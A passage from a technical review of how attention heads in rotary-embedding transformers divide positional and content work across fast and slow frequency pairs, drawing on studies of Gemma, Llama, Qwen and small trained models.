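where the sum runs over all other distances in the text. Each exponential shrinks towards zero as L grows, so for any fixed text length the weight can come as close to 1 as required.

Fast pairs make a positional pattern sharp because they need a much smaller L than slow pairs do. With ω = 1, the current token and the token two places back each score 0.46L² less than the previous token. A lead of 10 points, before dividing by √d, needs an L² of about 22. The slowest pair in a 128-dimensional head with a base of 10,000 barely turns in one step, so the same lead would need an L² of about 1.5 billion.

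A single fast pair isn't practical in a long text, however. Forty-four radians is almost exactly seven full turns, so with ω = 1 the token at distance 45 gets nearly the same weight as the previous token. Several fast pairs solve this, because they don't return to their starting angles together. If the three fastest pairs of the same head have equal lengths, the sum of their cosines falls from 3 at the previous token to about 1.9 both at its neighbours and at distance 45.

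*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) analyses rotary models that compute with finite precision, as real ones do. With conventional rotations, which never repeat exactly, a head can imitate looking back a fixed number of steps only while the right token's score exceeds all others by a margin that depends on the precision. The pattern can therefore hold up to some text length, but not for every length.

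Gemma 7B has heads of this kind in its first layer, where they couldn't form without position encoding. Head 8 attends to the previous token and head 5 to the current token. Head 5 seems to duplicate what the residual stream already does, and Barbero and colleagues suggest it may be a training "bug".

To test whether these heads use the construction in the proof, Barbero and colleagues compared each score with its maximum, which the head would reach if the query and key pointed the same way after rotation. For tokens 2 to 7 of one text, head 5's score for each token's own position was 70% to 81% of the maximum. Head 8's score for the previous token was only 18% to 45% of the maximum, but still at least 10 percentage points above its score for the current token. The researchers call the resemblance to their construction striking, which fits head 5 better than head 8. Head 8 evidently doesn't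 need close alignment, since a 10-point lead is already large.

### Why one rotating pair can't hold a match at every distance

A content head, by contrast, should find a matching token wherever it is, but rotation makes the token's score depend on its position. Theorem 6.1 states that, in a long enough text, a head with a single rotating pair can't give a target token nearly all its attention at every position the token could occupy.

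The proof rearranges the tokens so that the target no longer has the highest score, which it needs to receive more than half the weight. If the target's score is positive, the proof moves the target to a distance at which rotation makes the score negative. If the target still has the highest score, every other score must be negative too, so the proof moves another token to a distance at which its score is positive. Such distances always exist in a long enough text, because the multiples of ω come arbitrarily close to every angle on the circle.

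The theorem assumes that each token's query and key stay the same when it moves, that the head has only two dimensions, and that the text can be as long as the proof requires. The required length varies widely. If the target's key starts out aligned with the query, they point in opposite directions after half a turn. At the slowest speed in the 128-dimensional head, that takes about 27,000 tokens with a base of 10,000 and about 1.3 million with a base of 500,000. Barbero and colleagues think raising the base helps with long texts because the slow pairs stay aligned for longer.

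The proof doesn't cover real heads, which have dozens of pairs. Barbero and colleagues consider the single-pair case informative because they often saw narrow bands of slow pairs with much longer vectors than the rest. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) later analyzed whole heads in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*. They found that raising the base helps a model tell tokens apart but makes it worse at telling positions apart. In their experiments, having many heads and layers was not enough to overcome this.

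In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) allow any fixed query and keys, whose lengths can differ from pair to pair. They split the difference between the scores of two competing keys into a slow part and a fast part. Over a long range of distances, the fast part behaves like random noise with an average near zero. Its variance is half the sum of the squared amplitudes of the fast pairs.

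For example, suppose the slow pairs give the right token a steady lead of 5 points. If the squared amplitudes of the fast pairs add up to 25, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the wrong token scores higher at about 8% of distances. If they add up to 6.25, that happens at 0.2% of distances. Weakening the fast pairs makes these reversals rarer, but it also makes the head less sensitive to exact position. As the text gets longer, more pairs complete enough turns to count as fast. Wu, Du and Peng show that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which one comparison between two keys can't both keep reversals within a chosen limit and keep sensitivity to position above a chosen minimum.

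So the concern behind Theorem 6.1 also applies to heads with many frequencies, but their error rate rises rather than failure being certain. The limit also applies to a single comparison in a single head, and a model can use different heads for content and position. If Du and colleagues are right, that separation may not be enough. Still, the version of Llama-3-8B that Xiao and colleagues tested with DuoAttention found a needle in texts of over a million tokens, so these limits don't prevent simple retrieval at that length.

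Small trained models show the same trade-off. Jerad and colleagues trained transformers on artificial languages and measured the longest strings the models could classify perfectly. When the answer depended on the last symbol, models with RoPE handled longer strings than models without position encoding at six of the seven bases tested. When it depended on the first symbol, or on whether "ab" occurred anywhere, models with RoPE did worse at every base.

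### Slow and fast pairs in Gemma 7B

To see how these constraints affect a trained model, Barbero and colleagues ran Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotations and measured the average length of each of the 128 pairs in the queries and keys. In every layer, the slowest pairs were the longest on average. Fast pairs were noticeably long mainly in the first and last layers. In the first layer, the two positional heads, 5 and 8, stood out for their use of fast pairs. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, had no such pattern.

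The distribution of pair lengths in the queries was nearly the same for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B has a similar distribution despite its base of 500,000. Its band of long pairs starts at about 0.0003 radians per token, compared with about 0.0006 in Gemma 7B. This suggests that models use pairs that rotate slowly enough in absolute terms, and that a higher base gives them more of these pairs. Broader surveys of frequency use cover many more models.

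The length of a pair sets only an upper limit on its influence. A pair contributes |qᵢ| |kᵢ| times the cosine of the angle between the two rotated vectors, so two long vectors at right angles contribute nothing. Even a large contribution has no effect if it is the same for every token, because softmax weights depend only on differences between scores. A model with long slow pairs could be using them to match content, but their length doesn't prove that it does.

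The best evidence that they affect attention is a head that uses both kinds of pair. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, as when "m" follows the apostrophe in "I'm", and otherwise to the start token. Apostrophes in the previous position scored about 7, the start token about 2, and all other tokens between roughly 0 and −12.

Barbero and colleagues believe that fast pairs detect an apostrophe one step back and that a slow pair makes the start token the default. They calculated from the slow pair's query and key values that it adds 24.9 to the start token's score and subtracts 85.5 from that of any other token. The difference is divided by 16, the square root of the head's 256 dimensions, which gives the start token a lead of 6.9 from this pair alone.

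The pair turns by 0.0002 radians per token, or about a quarter turn over Gemma's 8,000-token context, which could reduce the contribution of a perfectly aligned query and key to zero. The published values imply that this head's query and the start token's key begin 43° apart and that rotation first brings them closer together. The start token's contribution rises from 25 to 34 and then falls to 21 at 8,000 tokens, while the contribution for other tokens stays below −85. The start token's contribution would turn negative only at about 11,000 tokens. The head therefore works throughout its training context but, as Theorem 6.1 would suggest, should fail at somewhat longer distances.

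Recognizing a start token is a very simple kind of content matching. The example shows that a slow pair can carry information about what a token is, but not that slow pairs carry the subtler matches that retrieval heads need. Barbero and colleagues also didn't ablate the pair to confirm its role.

### Stopping the slowest rotations

If slow pairs carry content and their rotation only interferes, stopping the rotation should do no harm and might help. Barbero and colleagues call this p-RoPE, where p is the share of pairs that still rotate. The other pairs still contribute to the score, but their contribution no longer depends on distance. With a base of 10,000 and p = 0.75, the pairs that stop rotating are those that would take more than about 6,300 tokens to complete a turn.

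They trained models with 2 billion parameters from scratch on English Wikipedia and, separately, on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The validation perplexities were:

| Position encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| 0.75-RoPE | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| 0.75-RoPE reversed (fastest quarter stopped) | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
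| 0.25-RoPE | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |

On Wikipedia, 0.75-RoPE lowered perplexity by 0.5% compared with ordinary RoPE. This is 0.0048 nats of loss, or 6% of the improvement from adding RoPE. On FlanV2 the gain was effectively zero, at 0.01%. The reversed version, which stops the fastest quarter of the pairs from rotating, also did slightly better than ordinary RoPE on Wikipedia. That result is hard to explain with the theory, because stopping those pairs should have damaged positional heads.

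In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at five sizes from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on web text in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The 0.75-RoPE models were slightly worse than ordinary RoPE at the smallest size and slightly better at the other four. At 217 million parameters, perplexity was 18.2269 with 0.75-RoPE and 18.2377 with RoPE, a difference of 0.0006 nats. That is smaller than the spread between runs with different random seeds, which was about 0.001 to 0.002 nats at that size. Barbero and colleagues' Wikipedia gain would be clearly above that spread, but they trained under different conditions and don't report a spread of their own.

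The perplexities in both studies show that stopping the slowest quarter of the rotations does no measurable harm to average prediction, but they don't test the predicted benefit, which is better matching over long distances. The average Wikipedia article in the training set was about 3,200 bytes long, or well under 1,000 tokens, and over that distance even the fastest of the stopped pairs would have turned by less than 1 radian. Average prediction can also be misleading, since *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* reports models that had low perplexity on long texts but could no longer retrieve information from them.

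Karypis and colleagues' own method supports the idea better. They let each model learn the speed of every pair, with the same speeds in all heads. Although the method didn't require it, training pushed the slowest pairs' speeds towards zero and left the fastest nearly unchanged. Models with learned speeds did better than those with RoPE at every size, and at the largest size RoPE would have needed 3.4% more compute to match them.

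But the learned speeds also give some support to the idea of scores fading with distance. In each model, one pair came to dominate the effect of position on the scores. It took about 2.2 times the training length to make a full turn, and it lowered the scores of distant tokens. The models with learned speeds were still better at finding a needle among distractors than those with ordinary RoPE, so some fading may be useful, as long as other pairs can preserve matches.

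### How much rotation a model needs

In *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) cut rotation much further. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and varied the share of dimensions that rotate in every head. When at least 10% of dimensions rotated, the loss was almost the same as with full rotation. In the smaller Llama-style model, 10% meant 6 of 64 dimensions, or three pairs. Rotating one pair or none gave a clearly higher loss.

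The poor result for 0.25-RoPE may not contradict this, because the two methods leave different speeds in place. 0.25-RoPE keeps only the fastest quarter of the original pairs, which all complete a turn within about 60 tokens at a base of 10,000. Partial rotation, as developers usually implement it, spreads the full range of speeds over the dimensions that rotate. If three pairs rotate, each pair would complete a turn in about 6, 135 or 2,900 tokens at the same base. A few pairs may be enough if they cover short, medium and long distances. The two studies differed in many other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

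The 10% figure also comes mainly from training loss. At a sequence length of 8,192 tokens, the models with 10% rotation did slightly worse than those with 25% or more. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) tested a rotary variant on long-context tasks in a 1-billion-parameter model. As fewer dimensions rotated, the variant's scores gradually improved, then collapsed at the longer lengths. The smallest share of rotating dimensions that is enough for average prediction can therefore be too small for long texts.

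Developers have not settled on one value. Khan and colleagues list the settings of several released models, to which Gemma 4 adds another design:

| Models | Share of each head's dimensions that rotate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Qwen3-Next | 25% |
| Phi-2 | 40% |
| Nemotron-4-340B, GLM-4.5 | 50% |
| Llama series, most earlier Qwen models | 100% |
| Gemma 4, layers that read the whole text | 25%, fastest pairs only |
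| Gemma 4, layers that read only nearby text | 100% |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) cites Barbero and colleagues for the design of its whole-text layers, which use p-RoPE with p = 0.25 and a base of 1 million. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) reports that in the 31-billion-parameter version, each head in these layers has 256 pairs, of which 64 rotate. By the p-RoPE formula, the slowest of the 64 completes a turn in about 190 tokens, so any match that has to hold over thousands of tokens must depend on the 192 pairs that don't rotate.

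Gemma 4 isn't evidence that p = 0.25 would work in every layer, because in most versions five of every six layers attend only to nearby text and use ordinary RoPE, so they can supply information about local order. Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, also presents p-RoPE as a way to save memory. The larger versions use the same vectors as keys and values, apart from a fixed rescaling and the rotation, so the cache can store 512 numbers for the value and only the 128 rotated numbers for the key. The total is 640 numbers instead of 1,024, which is the 37.5% reduction Google DeepMind reports. The two smallest versions use p-RoPE without sharing keys and values, so saving memory may not be the only reason to use it.

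The Pythia models can be used to check whether rotation explains why so few heads do most of the copying. Three quarters of the dimensions in each of their heads don't rotate, so every head has many dimensions it can use to match content regardless of distance. Yet in Wang's ablations, removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated a large part of the induction gain in both Pythia models. A few heads can therefore matter this much without full rotation, at least when copying a block of 128 tokens. For retrieval over thousands of tokens, the clearest test would be to train otherwise identical models with different values of p and compare how many retrieval heads each develops.

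## Measurements of trained models: which heads use which rotary frequencies

Barbero and colleagues' examples from Gemma 7B fit a division of labour in which fast pairs handle position and slow pairs handle content. A few heads in one model can't establish that this holds in general, so later researchers measured many heads in several models. They needed definitions of "positional" and "content" that didn't rely on someone inspecting attention maps.

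### Swapping tokens to classify heads

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, classify a head by what happens to its scores when earlier tokens change places. Suppose a head gives a score of 6 to "Paris" at position 3 and a score of 1 to "cheese" at position 9, and the two words then swap. If position 3 still scores 6, although it now holds "cheese", the head is positional on this text. If "Paris" still scores 6 at position 9, the head is symbolic, which is their term for a content head. Let L(x, j) be the score that the current token gives to token x at position j. For every reordering π of the earlier tokens, the definitions require:

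positional: L(x_π(j), j) = L(xⱼ, j)

symbolic: L(xⱼ, π(j)) = L(xⱼ, j)

A head without position encoding is symbolic on every text. Any head is positional on a text whose keys are all identical.

A head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives every token the same score. If the head is positional, replacing "Paris" at position 3 with "cheese" doesn't change the score. If it is also symbolic, moving "cheese" to position 9 doesn't change the score either, so "Paris" at position 3 and "cheese" at position 9 score the same. Urrutia and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this to heads that are nearly positional and nearly symbolic. It shows that the variance of the scores is at most the average squared change from replacing tokens plus the average squared change from moving them, so these heads must spread their attention almost evenly.

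To measure real heads, the researchers divide a text into blocks, swap two of them, and compare the average attention weight at the two places. If the weights are (a, b) before the swap and (a′, b′) after it, then

positional score = cosine of the angle between (a′, b′) and (a, b)

symbolic score = cosine of the angle between (a′, b′) and (b, a)

The final scores are averages over many swaps, in which swaps between blocks with very different weights count more.

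Suppose two blocks have weights of 0.08 and 0.02, and the weights follow the blocks when they swap. The symbolic score is 1, but the positional score is 0.47 rather than 0, because attention weights are never negative. The flatter the attention, the closer the two scores get. The cosine also ignores the overall size of the weights, so the scores describe a head's type but not how strongly it attends. A head that gives the blocks 0.0008 and 0.0002 gets the same scores.

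### Frequency use in five models

Urrutia and colleagues gave five models a list of 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favourite colour. They then swapped sentences at nine evenly spaced places in the list. The models were the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and two sizes each of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2, with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

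To connect behaviour with frequency, they treated each rotary pair as a separate small head. They computed attention weights from that pair's contribution alone, then calculated its positional and symbolic scores. Slow pairs behaved symbolically, and moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. In Gemma 2, this pattern held across all 26 layers, each with 8 heads. Among whole heads, more were positional in early layers and more were symbolic in late layers.

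Geometry alone explains part of this match. The list is roughly 1,500 tokens long, and over that distance Gemma 2's slowest pair turns by only about 9 degrees. Its contribution barely depends on position, so it almost has to be symbolic. The positional behaviour of faster pairs is more informative, because those pairs could still have given different tokens different scores. But the sentences differ only in the name and the colour, so swapping two of them leaves most tokens unchanged. This probably makes heads look more positional than they would on ordinary text.

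Some heads scored high on both measures at the highest rotary frequencies. Urrutia and colleagues interpret this as nearly uniform attention, in line with their theorem, but it could also come from averaging over each sentence. The fastest pair of dimensions makes a full turn in 6.3 tokens, about the length of one sentence, so its attention could vary sharply from token to token and the sentence averages would still be almost equal.

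How symbolic or positional a head is depends on which rotary pairs dominate its attention scores. One head in the middle of Gemma 2 was both fairly symbolic and fairly positional. Most of the length of its key vectors was in the slowest pairs, and some was spread over pairs with intermediate speeds.

Whether a head behaves positionally or symbolically also depends on the text. When the question was about the first sentence in the list, most heads behaved symbolically. As the researchers moved the relevant sentence towards the end, the balance gradually shifted towards positional behaviour. It is therefore risky to label a head as positional or symbolic from one prompt.

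### Small models with one or two frequencies

These measurements show that behaviour and frequency are correlated. To test whether frequency limits what a head can learn, Urrutia and colleagues trained transformers with one layer, one head and one rotary pair, and varied the pair's speed from no rotation to one full turn over the whole text. Each text had 32 tokens followed by a query. In the index task, the query was a number and the model had to return the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, the query was a symbol and the model had to return the number paired with it.

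Models with slow pairs failed the index task but learned retrieval, while models with faster pairs did the reverse. In the trained index models, all the keys pointed in the same direction and the query's angle encoded the requested position p, so position i scored in proportion to cos(ω(p − i)). If the pair makes half a turn over the text, the right position scores higher than its neighbours by about 0.45% of the maximum. At a hundredth of that speed, the gap is 10,000 times smaller, and the head would need enormously long vectors to turn it into a difference in attention.

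Another task needed both abilities. The queried symbol appeared at least twice with different numbers, and the model had to return the most recent number. Models with one pair couldn't do this, but models with two pairs could if one pair didn't rotate and the other rotated slowly enough. The unrotated pair finds the matching symbols, and the rotating pair selects the most recent of them.

The wrong speed also affected where in the text the models made mistakes. On the index task with a pair that was too slow, accuracy was lowest in the middle. A position there has close competitors on both sides, while one at the edge has them on only one. On the retrieval task with a pair that was too fast, accuracy was highest in the middle. The head can align the query and key for a match halfway through the text, but rotation then misaligns them for matches nearer either end.

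In these models, "fast" means fast relative to a text of 33 tokens. A pair that makes half a turn over 4,096 tokens rotates only 0.00077 radians per token. That is about the speed of pair 50 out of 64 in a 128-dimensional head with a base of 10,000, and most researchers would call it slow. The experiments are good evidence that speed limits what a single pair can do at a given text length. They are weaker evidence about large models, which have dozens of pairs per head and can divide work between layers.

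### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

On an attention map, the weights of a previous-token head form a diagonal line, or "slash". Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads that form such lines at any distance between tokens. A head's slash score at distance Δ is the average weight that tokens give to the token Δ places earlier. They counted a head if its score was at least 0.1, so a head can qualify even if 90% of its attention goes elsewhere.

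On 500 long texts, each cut to 6,000 tokens, Gemma 7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had slash heads at distances from 0 to 4. Fainter lines also appeared at distances above 1,000, with scores of around 0.001. These lines are weak, since a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.0004 at a distance of 1,000.

The short-range pattern depends little on what the text means. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the texts with random tokens, most slash heads kept more than half of their score, and many scored higher.

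The reason seems to be that these heads compute nearly the same vectors for every token. The researchers measured how much of the total squared length of a head's queries, before rotation, lay along a single direction, and did the same for its keys. In each model, the average over slash heads was above 90% for the queries, the keys or both, and the averages over all heads were lower. The residual vectors that these heads take as input varied much more, so the heads must discard most of what distinguishes one token from another.

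Cheng and colleagues traced how this happens in first-layer heads. In Gemma and Llama, the vectors for different tokens share a common component, and the query and key matrices mostly pick it up. Qwen2.5 adds a constant vector to every query and key, which is large enough to dominate the rest.

If a head's queries and keys are the same for every token, RoPE's sum of cosines depends only on the distance between tokens. The head attends Δ tokens back if its weights make the cosines peak together at that distance, much as in Barbero and colleagues' construction. Such a head is also positional by Urrutia and colleagues' definition. This mechanism works best if the keys are nearly constant, because if only the queries are nearly constant, different tokens can still get different scores at the same distance.

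The contribution of each group of pairs can be worked out for an idealized head with 64 pairs, all with an amplitude of 1, and a base of 10,000. The table shows how far each group's total falls when the key is 1, 10 or 100 tokens away from the preferred distance:

| Pairs | Fall at 1 token | Fall at 10 tokens | Fall at 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 fastest | 1.90 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
| 21 medium | 0.005 | 0.47 | 16.6 |
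| 22 slowest | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.11 |

The fast pairs account for almost all of the separation between the right token and its neighbours. By 100 tokens away, some fast pairs have rotated back into alignment, but the medium pairs now lower the attention score too. The slow pairs contribute almost nothing at any of these distances. As in signal processing, a sharp peak requires a wide range of frequencies. A positional head therefore has to spread the length of its query and key vectors over many pairs, while a content head can concentrate it in a few slow ones.

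Cheng and colleagues tested this by leaving six pairs at a time (about 10% of the total) unrotated and measuring the slash scores again. Scores fell most when the six pairs were fast, mildly when they were medium and least when they were slow. The order was the same in all three models.

The researchers also proved that training a simplified two-layer transformer with gradient descent can produce a slash head in the first layer that feeds an induction head in the second. The proof assumes that all token vectors share a component and that the cosines of the fast pairs add up to a sharp peak. These conditions are sufficient, but large models may learn slash heads for other reasons.

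### Conflicting claims about fast and slow pairs

Chiang and Yogatama (2025) disagree that fast pairs are so useful. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, they argue that models can't make good use of strongly rotated dimensions for long-distance attention. In the three language models they analyzed, those dimensions did not help answer questions about long texts.

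Oka, Hanafusa and colleagues try to reconcile such findings in *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings Through Frequency Entropy* (2026). They describe the method in more detail in a non-peer-reviewed Japanese conference paper, *周波数エントロピーによる位置埋込みの解明* (2026). There they attribute three conflicting claims to earlier work: that fast pairs matter and slow ones are unnecessary (Barbero and colleagues), that models don't use fast pairs (Chiang and Yogatama), and that slow pairs tend to contribute to long-range dependencies (Hong and colleagues, 2024).

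Their method starts with the length of one pair's part of the query at each of 4,096 tokens. They treat these 4,096 numbers as a signal and break it down into rhythms, as an engineer would with a sound. Let pₖ be the share of the signal's power at rhythm k, out of K rhythms. The frequency entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ / log₂ K

The value is near 0 if a few rhythms carry most of the power and near 1 if the power is spread evenly. These rhythms are patterns in how a pair's length rises and falls along the text, and they are separate from the pair's fixed rotation speed.

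The researchers calculate the entropy in two ways. The first averages over short windows of 1,024 tokens and gives the lowest entropy for pairs whose length stays high throughout the text. These pairs tend to sit next to each other in "frequency bands". The second uses the whole text, leaves out the constant part of the signal, and gives the lowest entropy for pairs whose length rises and falls regularly.

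They applied both measures to Llama 4 Scout, in which some layers use RoPE and others have no position encoding. Regular rhythms appeared in the rotary layers but not in the others, and Gemma 2 had none. The rhythms in Scout's rotary layers are puzzling because rotation doesn't change a pair's length, so a layer's own rotation can't create a rhythm in that length. The rhythms may come from earlier layers or from a measurement error. Pairing conventions differ between models, so an analysis could combine dimensions that the model doesn't rotate together, and the length of such a mismatched pair does change with position in the text.

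The frequency bands appeared in layers with and without RoPE, and there were more of them in the layers without it. Models therefore concentrate length in a few dimensions even without rotation. RoPE may influence which dimensions these are, but it can't be the only reason for the concentration.

Oka, Hanafusa and colleagues then tested which pairs matter by multiplying selected pairs in the queries and keys of four RoPE models by a factor α, without retraining. This multiplies the pairs' contribution to the attention score by α², so α = 0.1 leaves 1% of it. Perplexity rose when they damped the pairs in the frequency bands. It hardly changed when they damped pairs at the other extreme of the short-window measure, and it fell slightly when they damped the rhythmic pairs.

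Accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks barely changed when both apparently redundant groups were set to α = 0.1. The largest difference was a rise from 60.05% to 60.81% on MMLU for Llama 4 Scout. Llama-3-8B's scores were unchanged to two decimal places on all three, which may mean few of its pairs met the criteria for damping. None of these benchmarks requires finding a fact in a long text, so pairs that look redundant here could still matter for retrieval.

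The positions of the bands varied from layer to layer. Oka, Hanafusa and colleagues conclude that asking whether fast or slow pairs matter is too crude, since the answer depends on which layers a study examined. This explains some of the disagreement, but the claims also conflict less than they seem to when listed together. Fast pairs can be useless for matching distant tokens and still be essential for finding the previous token. Barbero and colleagues found only that models could do without rotating the slow pairs, not that they could do without the pairs themselves.

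The same distinction applies to a result in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, in which Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) found a band of long pairs in several models. Performance changed little when they stopped rotating the pairs slower than that band. They took this as a sign that models hardly use those slower pairs, but it shows only that the pairs don't need to rotate. Setting them to zero would be a better test of whether models use them.

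The bands may also be less scattered than the entropy results suggest. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, studied unusually large values in queries and keys, also known as massive values. Across models with quite different architectures, these values tended to occur in pairs that don't complete a full turn within the context. Such pairs are at the slow end of the spectrum, as in Gemma 7B, though exactly where depends on the base and the length of the text.

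### A measure from the weights alone

All these measurements require running the model on some text, and the results can depend on the text. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a measure called ρ that needs only a head's query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K. At distance Δ, RoPE places a rotation R(Δ) between them, so the score for two residual vectors depends on the matrix W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K. Bento splits this matrix into a part that ignores distance and a part that changes with it:

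W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K = W_QᵀW_K + W_Qᵀ(R(Δ) − I)W_K

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. For each distance, Bento divides the sum of the squared entries in the changing part by the same sum for the fixed part. ρ is the average of these ratios over the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the context length. If ρ is zero, the head's scores can't depend on distance at any of these distances.

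The ratio is easy to calculate for one rotary pair if the two rows of W_Q are orthogonal and equally long. W_Q then stretches everything equally, so its length cancels out. What remains is how far R(Δ) − I moves a vector relative to the vector's own length. Turning an arrow of length 1 by an angle φ moves its tip by 2 sin(φ/2). With φ = ωΔ, the ratio is

4 sin²(ωΔ/2)

At a distance of 2 tokens, this value is about 2.8 for the fastest pair of a 128-dimensional head with a base of 10,000, and about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the slowest. Averaged over distances up to 4,096 tokens, it is 1.9 for the fastest pair and 0.02 for the slowest. If all the query rows of a head are orthogonal and the two rows of each pair are equally long, ρ is the average of such values over the head's pairs, weighted by each pair's strength. A low ρ then means that most of the head's strength is in slow pairs.

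Bento compared ρ with induction scores in four models:

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads rank by ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

Induction heads match content, so this fits the division of labour. But low ρ doesn't identify them, because the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B is about 300 heads, and the strongest induction heads are only ten of those. Bento describes low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction, but a correlation of this size can't show that it is necessary. Depth could also explain part of the correlation. Early heads tend to be positional and induction heads can't form in the first layer, so ρ and the induction score might both depend on a head's layer.

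Bento stresses that ρ measures what a head's weights allow, not what the head does on a given text. A head with high ρ may still ignore position. ρ can also underestimate how much a head uses position, because it treats all directions in the residual stream alike. In Cheng and colleagues' slash heads, one component shared by all tokens dominates the scores. If that component mainly activates fast pairs, a head could depend strongly on position in practice even though most of its weights are in slow pairs. ρ also leaves out the constant vectors behind Qwen2.5's slash heads, and Bento tested only models without such vectors.

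Bento also tried to use ρ to extend a model's context. YaRN is a method that adapts RoPE to longer texts by changing the rotations. Bento applied it to Mistral-7B with a scaling factor of 4, once to all heads and once only to the half with the highest ρ:

| Heads changed | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| All | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| Half with the highest ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

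The targeted version does less damage, but it still multiplies perplexity at 4,096 tokens by 24. Both lengths are within the model's native context, so it needed no extension. Bento attributes the high values to testing near the context limit, yet the unchanged model does well at the same length. The experiment also lacks a control that changes a random half of the heads, or the half with the lowest ρ. Changing any half would probably do less harm than changing all of them, so the result doesn't show whether ρ picks the right heads.

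### Frequency use and the size of a head's effect

The measurements fairly consistently support a link between a head's type and the rotary frequencies it uses. They provide much less evidence on whether frequency use predicts how much worse a model performs without the head. Urrutia and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and Bento didn't ablate any heads in large models. Their measures also leave out the value and output matrices, which determine what a head writes. Doubling a head's query weights would sharpen its attention without changing ρ.

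The small models of Urrutia and colleagues connect frequency with accuracy, but each has only one head, so there are no other heads to compare it with. Oka, Hanafusa and colleagues measured perplexity in large models, but they damped pairs across all heads at once, so their results don't show which heads matter most. *DoPE* (Xiong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses another entropy measure to detect outlier frequency bands in attention maps. According to Cheng and colleagues, suppressing these bands without retraining helps models handle texts longer than those they trained on. This also connects frequencies with quality, but a gain from suppressing noise doesn't measure how much each head contributes.

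A head's type can be clear even when its effect is small. The previous-token head that Wang removed from GPT-2 small was clearly positional, but the model copied almost as well without it. GPT-2 doesn't use RoPE, but the rotary measurements don't rule out the same result in a model that does.

A direct test would ablate every head in one rotary model, singly and in groups, and check whether ρ or the symbolic score predicts the damage better than the head's layer does. It would need to measure both perplexity and recall, because positional heads that join the pieces of words could matter a great deal for ordinary prediction, while heads that use slow pairs might matter only when the answer is thousands of tokens away.

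## Controlled training runs: how heads specialise under rotary embeddings

Measurements of finished models can link a head's type to its rotary frequencies, but they can't show how the same model would have turned out with another position encoding. Researchers can test that by training small models that differ only in the encoding. Gu, Chen and colleagues did this in *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) and concluded that RoPE concentrates nearly all the positional work in a single head. If this also happened in large models, it would partly explain why a few heads matter so much.

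### Adding position or multiplying by it

Gu and colleagues treat each token's vector as the sum of a content part c and a position part p. The query and key inherit both parts, so a score in an additive encoding (leaving out the division by √d) is a sum of four products and a possible bias:

score(m, n) = q_c · k_c + q_c · k_p + q_p · k_c + q_p · k_p + b(m − n)

Absolute encodings add a position vector to each token at the input and have no bias b. ALiBi and the earlier Google language model T5 instead add b to the attention scores, and b is the same for all tokens at a given distance, whatever the tokens are.

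RoPE multiplies. If each rotary pair is written as a complex number, rotation by an angle φ is multiplication by e^(iφ), and Gu and colleagues write the score as

score(m, n) = Re[(q_c · k_c + q_c · k_p + q_p · k_c + q_p · k_p) · e^(i(m − n)ω)]

Moving a key one token further away can now lower or raise its contribution, depending on its starting angle, so the effect of distance varies between tokens.

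The formula is exact for a head with one rotary pair. A real head has many pairs, each rotating at its own speed, and no single factor that depends only on distance can represent them all. The contrast with additive biases still holds, because each pair multiplies its own part of the score.

### Two tasks and one dominant head

Gu and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 16 heads per layer on sequences of up to 128 random tokens. They compared six ways of handling position: RoPE, absolute positions, T5 biases, ALiBi, random position vectors and no position encoding.

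In the distance task, each sequence contained two "trigger" words, and the model had to predict which of several ranges the distance between them fell into. This required identifying both the words and their positions. In the counting task, the model had to predict how many words from a list of 20 appeared in the sequence, so position was irrelevant.

The model with RoPE learned the distance task fastest and reached the highest test accuracy, 92.64%. The model with absolute positions came second. With random vectors, the model memorized the training examples without learning the rule. The model with ALiBi did poorly, and the models with T5 biases or no encoding failed.

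The researchers then zeroed each head in turn. In the RoPE model, removing one head in the first layer cut accuracy on the distance task by about 60%, while removing any other head barely changed it. They call this the "single-head deposit pattern". It also appeared in a model with eight layers, but not in the RoPE model trained to count.

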